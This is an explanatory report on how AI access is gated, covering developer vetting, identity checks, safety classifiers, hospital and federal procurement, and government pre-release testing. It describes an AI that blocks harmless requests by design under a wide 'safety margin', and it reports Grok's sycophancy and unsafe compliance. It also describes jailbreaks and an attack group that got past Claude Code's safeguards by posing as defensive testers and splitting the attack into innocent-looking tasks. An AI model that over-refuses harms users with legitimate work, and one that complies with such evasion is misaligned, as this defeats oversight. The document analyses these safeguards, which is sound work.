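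OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. It later piloted longer text and reported that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger. The pilot involved a small number of customers working with OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how the limits would affect a determined propagandist.

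These findings are good evidence that ordinary spam and abuse were common, since OpenAI found them even though it had aimed its monitoring at politics and malware. The evidence that disinformation was rare is much weaker, because good disinformation looks like ordinary writing, as Porr's blog did. Another of Shevlane's interviewees, Alexis, thought it would not be hard to pose as a researcher studying fake news and secretly run a fake news factory from the same account.

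"Hundreds of actors" is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave no figures for how long they had been active, how much text they had produced or how many suspected cases it had investigated. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but published none with this account.

### From review to monitoring

On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application. In a forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, some developers were glad that the long delays were over. One worried about spending months on a product and learning after launch that they had misunderstood a rule.

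OpenAI removed the review completely in March 2023, when it began selling the model behind ChatGPT through its API. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. Developers also no longer had to register their applications. According to the policy text quoted in another thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI expected a mix of automated and manual monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively.

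A spokesperson gave a further reason in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, saying that reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, so OpenAI would now monitor traffic and investigate where necessary. An effective review would produce a high approval rate just as an unnecessary one would, because developers who know the rules are less likely to submit something that breaks them, and some of the approved applications had been changed at OpenAI's request. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI was under growing pressure to make a profit, and that an automated system could approve many more customers.

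Monitoring has an advantage over review because it covers what people do with an application rather than what its maker says it is for. Monitoring revealed the problem with AI Dungeon. Its disadvantage is that users are exposed to faults before OpenAI finds them. Under the old system, an application had almost no public users until OpenAI had looked at it. If OpenAI now takes ten days to find a fault in an application with 50,000 users, those users have already had 500,000 person-days of exposure.

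### Identity checks

OpenAI later brought back checks on customers, this time of their identity. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organisation status for access to its most advanced models. Rimjhim Singh of Business Standard reported that customers needed a government-issued identity document, that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that some organisations would not qualify.

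The process had become stricter by autumn 2026. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products require a check on the business, some a check on a person, and some both. A business may have to provide its registration number, official documents and a description of how it intends to use OpenAI's products. A person has to photograph an original identity document and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block.

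An identity check makes bans more effective. A banned customer can replace an anonymous account in minutes, but replacing a verified one requires a different identity document and a different face. The check also gives investigators a name. But it doesn't reveal what the customer will do or whether someone else is using the account. It would not have caught Porr, whose prompts came through a real student's legitimate account, and it doesn't stop people from reselling verified accounts.

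Honest customers can also fail the identity check, for example because OpenAI doesn't accept digital identity cards or documents from unsupported countries. Staff can't override the result, and customers can't get further details about the decision. Those who fail keep the access they already have, which limits the damage, but a small security firm may lose a contract because it can't use the newest model.

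### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Identity matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A company testing whether it has fixed a flaw may need the same exploit code as a thief. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) describes OpenAI's shift from restricting what its models could do to verifying who could use their most sensitive abilities. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused less often when vetted users asked for help with defence.

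In May OpenAI replaced this with a newer version. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard | General use, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs |
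| GPT-5.5-Cyber, limited preview | Fewest refusals, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

OpenAI shows how the access levels differ using a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asks for working code that exploits the flaw, default GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers a safer alternative, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, it writes the code and a server to test it on. If the user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack.

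OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. Vetted users therefore get fewer restrictions on abilities that the public model largely has already. This makes the public model's safeguards as important as the vetting, because anyone who gets past those safeguards has something close to the vetted version.

Someone can also gain access by stealing an account. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use log-in protection that resists phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. Organisations could instead confirm that their own log-in system had such protection.

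OpenAI still has to work out whether an attack is authorised. A security tester normally has a contract that names the systems to be tested, but the model receives only a web address and the user's claim to have permission. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about users, their targets and their permission to attack them. For now it relies on vetting, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. These may be enough for a few established security firms, but checking authorisation will become harder as the programme grows.

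OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, and that OpenAI planned to extend access to business customers and paying ChatGPT users afterwards. For internal work on Astra, OpenAI restricted access to tools and strengthened protection for the weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

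### Classifiers and the safety margin

Most users of frontier models never apply for special access. For them, the main gate is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the company prepared to restore the model after its recall that June, explains unusually clearly how a developer gates access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public behind strong classifiers. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards.

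A classifier can't perfectly separate safe requests from dangerous ones because many, such as a request to find flaws in code, could be either. Anthropic blocks these ambiguous requests along with the dangerous ones. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, knowing that the larger margin would frustrate users.

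The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model gets a million requests about computer security in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Widening the margin raises those rates to 99% and 5%.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
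| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 8% | 2% |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each extra harmful request it stops. It is justified if letting one harmful request through does more than 444 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. A request that leads to an attack on a hospital easily exceeds that threshold, but one that only saves a beginner an hour with a search engine does not.

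The answer also depends on how rare harmful requests are, because when they are very rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, the same wide margin would block about 44,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

Trusted access can reduce the number of harmless requests that are blocked. Suppose half of the harmless requests in the original example come from verified defenders, and the developer moves those defenders to a looser setting. The wide margin would then block 222 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it blocks, half as many as before, provided that no attackers had been verified. Defenders who can pass the vetting gain the most. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may not apply, and would then still have harmless requests blocked.

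When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier therefore still gets some help.

### When someone gets past a classifier

The safety margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier that should have been blocked, but that falls within the margin and is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. With a wider margin, more of the jailbreaks people find will be minor.

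Anthropic considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, and nobody had yet found a universal one. The company had a stake in that conclusion because the government had just restricted the model over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

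Before restoring the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic didn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't work out how much harmless work the improvement disrupts the way they can in the invented example.

Companies also lack an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These scores would be useful because headlines about jailbreaks usually say only that somebody got past a filter. Agreeing on the scores may be harder, since the model's developer often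 knows the most about a jailbreak and has the most to lose from a high score.

Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Logs record repeated attempts, and the developer can close the account.

### Misuse that nobody notices

OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on monitoring, so it matters how much misuse they find with it. Both publish threat reports describing people they have caught and banned. These reports are more useful than OpenAI's brief examples from 2022 because they explain what the people were trying to do and how the company responded, but they still mostly consist of selected cases. OpenAI's October 2025 count of more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 includes only those it found and chose to report.

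In November 2025, Anthropic described suspicious activity it had detected in mid-September. It had concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer systems. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. The group had pretended to be doing defensive testing and split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. OpenAI had faced a similar difficulty with Porr's blog, where the text looked fine and only its use was deceptive.

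The ten days began when Anthropic noticed the activity. To measure exposure fully, a threat report would also need to give the dates when the misuse started and when it first caused harm. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to share its threat reports with the American government before publication and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. That should help others respond sooner, but only to what Anthropic has already found.

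A count of banned accounts can't show how many the developer missed. Suppose a developer bans 300 accounts for misuse in three months. It missed about 33 others if its monitoring catches 90% of them, and 2,700 if it catches 10%. If the count doubles in the next three months, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at finding it.

A developer could estimate its detection rate by asking testers to misuse the API without warning its monitors. If the monitors caught 60 of 100 attempts, that would be more informative than another list of bans, though it would cover only the kinds of misuse the testers had thought of. Outside evidence can also help, such as a victim's computer logs or a confession, which is how Porr's blog became known.

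## Enterprise procurement and the staff who bypass it

In enterprise procurement, an organisation assesses and buys a product for its staff or clients. Its main strength as a checkpoint is that the reviewers know the patients, pupils or claimants the product will affect. They can refuse the product, but that does not stop staff who already have their own accounts from using it.

### One purchase, step by step

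Hospitals can get AI assistants that summarise patients' records. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained a connection to Epic, the leading American records system, around September 2026.

The purchase starts with a statement of need, in which a department writes down what the tool should do and for whom. This gives a general-purpose model an intended use, which it otherwise lacks. The hospital can test a specific task such as "Summarise the last admission for the doctor taking over", but "Reduce time spent on paperwork" is too broad, because a tool could meet that goal while leaving out a patient's allergy.

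The vendor then completes a security and privacy questionnaire, which typically covers encryption, log-ins, how long the vendor keeps data, whether it trains models on the data and which other companies handle it. The hospital's IT staff know how to judge the answers, so this step can catch real faults. But a tool could pass and still invent a diagnosis in one summary out of ten, because the questions don't cover the accuracy of the summaries.

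Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems lack AI governance* describes an earlier survey in which only nine of 30 health systems had a security vetting process for AI from outside vendors. They tended to trust large companies such as Epic and Microsoft more than startups. That is reasonable for data security, but a large company's model can still make things up.

Next, lawyers negotiate who pays for a data breach, what the vendor may do with patient records and how the hospital can end the contract. They can also agree on what happens when the model changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends requiring defined tests and documented approval for each update, and being able to suspend the system or return to the previous version. Without such a term, a hospital that tested one model in March may be using a different one by June.

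A pilot is usually the first time anyone sees how the model behaves on the hospital's own work. It reveals more if someone checks the output instead of only asking users whether they like it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of generative AI built into a records system. Doctors found the tool easy to use, so a satisfaction survey would have missed that it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the patient's record.

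Pilots can also be too short. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians said the hospital had made its decision before they could fully assess the AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. One recalled that the discussions had focused on pricing, quality, usability and compliance.

Pilot users can use a tool much more often than the staff who get it later. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, reports that 28 physicians at a European university hospital had 482 conversations with an assistant during a one-month pilot. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months. Monthly use averaged about 17 conversations per person in the pilot and about three afterward. People who use a tool more often probably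 learn its weaknesses faster.

The pilot was also small. Even if none of the 482 conversations had contained a serious error, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 160, by the usual rule of thumb for a run without incidents. At that rate, the wider rollout would have produced about 93 serious errors. The hospital did have the advantage of running an open-weight model on its own computers, so no outside developer could change it overnight.

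After the pilot, a committee decides whether to approve the purchase. It can restrict the tool to one department or require a doctor to check every summary. A doctor who has to read the whole record to check the summary saves no time, so many will presumably check only what looks odd. If nobody measured errors during the pilot, the committee has no error rate to weigh against the price.

The last step is monitoring. At Yuksel's hospital, users sent less feedback after the pilot, so the study recommends adding automated monitoring to voluntary reports. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail of what their AI tools had done within 30 days. In the same survey, 70% reported at least one failed AI pilot, though a failed pilot may mean that the hospital found a fault in time.

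### How often hospitals test

The best figures on testing come from the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. They mostly concern predictive models, an older kind of AI that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. A hospital can check such a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to past patients.

In the 2023 survey, about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota. Better-funded hospitals were more likely to do both. Paige Nong, who led the study, said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying products "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients.

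*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the 2024 survey. Of 1,752 hospitals using predictive models, 66% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had checked most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after deployment. A third did none of these checks for most of their models. The hospitals reported this themselves, and the survey did not measure how thorough the checks were.

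The study also compared these habits with the use of generative AI, meaning models that write text, inside the records system.

| Checks done on most predictive models | Share of hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to have generative AI already than those that did one or two, but much more likely to be planning it. They may be waiting until they have tested a tool, but the survey included no question about their reasons. More than a quarter of the hospitals that did no checks already had generative AI, though most did not.

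*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The paper compares this with 32% in 2024, but the 2024 figure counted only tools built into the records system. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 61%, nearly double. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Among the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer other than their records supplier.

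In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated for accuracy and for bias on their own data, and it repeated the question in 2026. Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 survey but reported only on adoption, so their paper does not show whether testing kept pace with adoption.

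The newest figure on testing comes from a much smaller survey. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), published in August, reports that 92% of health systems evaluate AI from outside vendors before deploying it. UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, and the research firm KLAS surveyed only 25 executives, so the 92% represents 23 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. UPMC also uses the announcement to promote its own testing platform.

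In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, "evaluate" could mean running formal test cases and requiring sign-off, or running a limited pilot. Only 11 of the 25 organisations had an environment for testing an outside vendor's tool. Some executives said testing was difficult when the AI was part of a larger vendor platform. This is common, since 61% of the hospitals using generative AI in 2025 got some of it from their records supplier.

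Generative tools also take more work to test. A hospital can check a sepsis model's scores by looking up which patients developed sepsis, but to check a scribe's notes, someone has to compare them with what the doctor and patient said. The errors are common enough to justify the effort. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025, of whom 141 used scribes. Although 55% of the users thought the notes were better than standard ones, 32% saw errors often or always. Twenty users, or 14%, reported errors with significant or critical implications.

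Hospitals face mixed outside pressure to test AI tools. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026). But in December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement that certified records software include model cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. Small hospitals that can't run their own tests would then see less of the vendor's evidence.

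### Federal reviewers and Grok

Even when reviewers test a model's behaviour, their findings may not stop the purchase. The American government bought xAI's chatbot, Grok, although several groups of officials had raised concerns about it.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) gives the fullest account, based largely on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok because it was concerned about weak safeguards, hard-to-trace training data and too little red-teaming by xAI. In November 2024, the National Security Agency completed a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, such as Anthropic's Claude. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

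In July 2025, shortly after Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the Pentagon gave its developer, xAI, a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, was also working on a deal with xAI that summer. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped the original deal because of such posts, according to FedScoop.

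The deal was back by September, when GSA (2025) announced an agreement making Grok available across the government at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. An agency hardly needs a budget request at that price, so it loses one of the usual occasions to ask whether the product is any good.

GSA's own AI team continued to study the model. According to The Wall Street Journal, the team's report found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. Grok complied too readily with instructions when it ran without extra safeguards. The team sent the report to senior officials. Futurism, summarising the Journal's reporting, adds that the concerns reached the head of GSA and included sycophancy and susceptibility to manipulation.

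The finding applies to "unguarded configurations", and an agency could add filters and instructions that make the same model behave better. A fair purchasing test would examine the version staff will use. The finding would still be useful to a buyer because it shows how much depends on those additions.

The reviews had some effect. GSA kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal staff can try different models, largely because of safety concerns. The site still displayed xAI's logo because officials had been told to put it there. But in February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified settings. Its responsible AI team had also circulated memos about Grok, and the team's head, Matthew Johnson, had left about two weeks before the agreement, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

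GSA told the Journal that it had rigorously evaluated xAI's models and followed established procedures. A Pentagon spokesman welcomed xAI as a national champion. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, and unlike Anthropic, xAI had agreed to let the military use its model for all lawful purposes. A buyer may accept a less safe model for reasons like these, but it should explain publicly why they outweigh the warning.

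Individual agencies seem to have been less keen. Reuters counted more than 400 federal uses of AI with a named vendor, according to AIChief, and Grok or xAI was named in only three. This may be partly because Grok arrived later than its rivals, but it still suggests that making a model available to every agency does not mean many will choose it.

### A city chatbot, a school chatbot and a regulator's pilot

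New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and was meant to draw on the city's web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, found that its answers described practices that are illegal in New York as legal. These included landlords turning away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers taking a share of workers' tips and shops refusing cash.

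The chatbot had been public for about five months by then. The reporters needed no special access or technical skill to find the errors. A few of the city's own lawyers, each asking twenty questions about the laws they enforce, would probably have found the same errors in an afternoon. Mayor Eric Adams defended keeping the chatbot online while the city fixed it, and the city added stronger warnings to check its answers. In early 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

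In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot meant to guide pupils and parents through school services, under a contract worth up to $6 million with a startup called AllHere. Three months later AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district took the chatbot offline. A former AllHere employee said the company had handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's privacy rules. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors by inflating the company's revenue.

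The district's review therefore missed problems that purchasing departments are supposed to be good at finding. A check of AllHere's accounts and customers might have revealed more than any test of its chatbot. New York's chatbot, by contrast, was backed by one of the world's most stable software companies and still gave illegal advice. Buyers need to check both the vendor and the product, because passing one check is poor evidence of passing the other.

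In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, ran a pilot to test whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Staff and the model, Meta's Llama 2, each summarised the same five submissions. Assessors scored the summaries without being told that a machine had written some of them. The human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%. The model missed nuance and context and sometimes emphasised minor points. Assessors thought it could create more work, because staff would have to go back to the original documents.

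Llama 2 was already dated, and a current frontier model would do far better, but the method is still good. The regulator chose a task its staff did, compared the model with people doing the same task, and did not tell the assessors which work came from the model. Five documents were enough to show that this model was not ready, but would be far too few to show that a better one was safe.

### Federal rules for buying AI

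In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI, one of which governs how federal agencies use it. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and give people affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can test it by sending queries and observing the answers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and small pilots can be exempt.

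The other memorandum, on buying, bars vendors from training their public models on an agency's non-public data without consent. It also tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and to secure the right to keep testing a product after purchase. In December 2025 OMB added rules for language models, following an order by President Trump against "woke AI". Contracts must now require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and agencies must ask vendors for documents such as model cards.

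Cloud services that handle federal data normally need authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security programme. FedRAMP examines how well a service protects data but, like a hospital's questionnaire, does not establish whether a chatbot's answers are right.

The testing requirement is sensible, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because it depends on how an agency uses the AI, and agencies often buy a chatbot before anyone knows how it will be used. An assistant that drafts memos is not high-impact. If a caseworker later starts asking it which disability claims look weak, it may have become high-impact without a new purchase to prompt a review.

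In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Branch (2025) argued that GSA's Grok agreement violated the government's binding rules on AI safety and neutrality. Branch works for the campaign group Public Citizen, which asked OMB to suspend the deployment. A weakness of these rules is that OMB has to enforce them against purchases that its own administration wants.

In May 2026 the White House cyber office was developing a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments deployed them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. This could help a small city, which has no red team and little bargaining power. A single well-equipped tester could also do the work once, so that thousands of governments wouldn't have to repeat it.

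But the Pentagon would be an odd choice for some of this testing. It could test whether a model helps with hacking, but it would be unlikely to check a model's answer on whether a New York landlord may refuse a housing voucher. Three months earlier, it had also agreed to use Grok in classified settings despite warnings from its own staff. Central testing would work best as a first filter, with each buyer still testing the model on its own task.

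The executive order that followed in June did not make such tests a condition of government purchases. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe a voluntary review before release, which could delay businesses' access to new models. They warn that voluntary terms tend to end up in procurement standards and contracts. Procurement may be the more realistic route to mandatory testing, since the government can refuse to buy a model even if it has no power to ban it.

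### How many staff go around the process

All of this applies only to tools that an organisation buys. Staff can also open a personal account and paste in their work.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those who used AI at work, about 70% used free public tools. Forty-eight percent said they had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into public AI tools, and 44% said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. People may understate rule-breaking even in an anonymous survey. However, "company information" could mean anything from a customer database to a sales slogan, so some of what they shared may have been harmless.

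Measurements of network traffic do not depend on self-reporting. Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking data transfers, published such measurements from its customers in January 2026. Among people using generative AI at work, 47% used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Since 9% used both, about 38% used only personal accounts.

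Netskope profits when companies worry about this, but the figures show the problem shrinking, which doesn't especially help its case. They probably understate personal use across the economy, because Netskope's customers have already decided to pay for monitoring and its software can't detect an employee photographing a document with a personal phone.

The average organisation in Netskope's data had 223 incidents a month in which users sent data to AI apps in breach of policy. An incident may be a serious leak or a harmless document that matched a filter, so the figure measures the workload of security staff better than it measures damage.

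Health workers have the same habits and often little guidance. *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* reports that only 18 of 372 students agreed that staff were trained to use AI clinically, and 36 of 359 thought its use was sufficiently regulated. These are students' impressions, and some hospitals may have had rules that nobody mentioned to them, but a rule is little help to someone deciding whether to paste a patient's history into a chatbot if they don't know it exists.

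*Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, explains that nurses who use general-purpose AI without a workplace policy, training or support have to judge its accuracy, protect patients' information and take responsibility for mistakes on their own. If the hospital bought the AI formally, it would divide this work among IT staff, lawyers and a clinical committee.

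In summer 2025, even the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were marked "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material. Four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, said the uploads set off several automated security warnings (Sakellariadis, *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*).

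The department blocked ChatGPT for its staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for special access soon after arriving, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. CISA's spokeswoman confirmed that he had used it under an authorised temporary exception and said he last did so in mid-July 2025. The department opened an internal review of the uploads, but IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* reported that the review's findings were unclear. Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about the matter in February.

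The agency had given him permission to use the tool, so he did not bypass the block in secret. The trouble came from what he put into it. The agency's security software at least recorded the uploads, which would not have happened on a home computer. But nobody appears to have decided in advance which documents the exception covered, or made sure that the software would block the others.

### Bans and approved tools

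A common objection to bans is that people keep using the AI tools in secret. New York's schools had this problem when they blocked ChatGPT in 2023, because the block didn't cover pupils' own phones. JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinics, argues that simply banning these tools can backfire and create liability, and recommends an acceptable-use policy instead.

Netskope's figures fit the argument, because use of personal accounts fell as employers supplied company accounts. They don't prove it, since many of the same companies may have blocked personal accounts at the same time. The most effective policy may be to block personal accounts on the same day that company accounts become available.

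An approved tool solves the data problem better than the accuracy problem. An invented hospital with 1,000 staff shows why.

| Policy | Staff using personal accounts | Staff using an approved tool | Total using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Ban | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Approved tool | 100 | 600 | 700 |

Half as many people send patient data to outside accounts with the approved tool as under the ban. But three and a half times as many are exposed to the model's mistakes, and staff may trust the tool more because the hospital chose it. If the hospital tested only the vendor's security, it has reduced the risk to patient data but increased the risk from the model's mistakes without measuring it.

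The hospital can do something about mistakes made in a tool it controls, so the risk of mistakes is not a good reason to prefer the ban. It can keep logs, have a doctor check 200 summaries a month against the records, and turn the tool off if they are bad, though this advantage depends on someone reading the logs. If 200 people secretly use personal accounts, the hospital can do none of this and may learn of a mistake only when a patient is harmed.

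Bans make more sense when they are short or cover only a particular kind of data. A hospital that needs six weeks to test an AI scribe can reasonably tell staff not to use one until the test is finished, provided it gives them a date. The ban becomes harder to defend if the six weeks turn into a year, because staff can see their friends using the same technology at home.

The approved tool also has to be good enough that people want it. The Department of Homeland Security had built its own chatbot, DHSChat, to keep sensitive material inside government networks, but the acting head of its cybersecurity agency still asked for ChatGPT. The US health department instead gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*.

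## Government testing and filing before release

A government can set release conditions that cover everyone the developer wants to reach, while a hospital or agency that turns down a model protects only its own staff and clients. Before a launch, the government can ask for a test of the model, a document about it, or an application for permission to release it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how a country might phase in safety testing and regulatory approval of AI models. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies, such as government institutes, then run tests too. Eventually regulators use the results to decide whether a high-risk model may launch, and can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

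Britain and the United States have skilled government testers who can't stop a launch, while China requires permission to launch but mostly tests for things other than dangerous abilities.

| Arrangement | What the state gets | When | Can it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American testing agreements | Access to the model | Often before release | No |
| California's SB 53 | A public report | By launch day | No |
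| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A confidential report | Usually by launch day | No, but it can restrict or recall the model later |
| China's registration | Documents and a chance to test the service | Before a launch to the public | Yes |

When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026, it used export controls, not its testing agreements.

### How government testers get access

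Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depend on voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

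In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, so some of those evaluations may have taken place after launch. NIST didn't say how many of them led a developer to change or delay anything.

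Government testers can see much more than a customer can. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could answer a dangerous question. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave testers at UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards that year, along with a version of the model with some guardrails removed and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous answers. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately, and it turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

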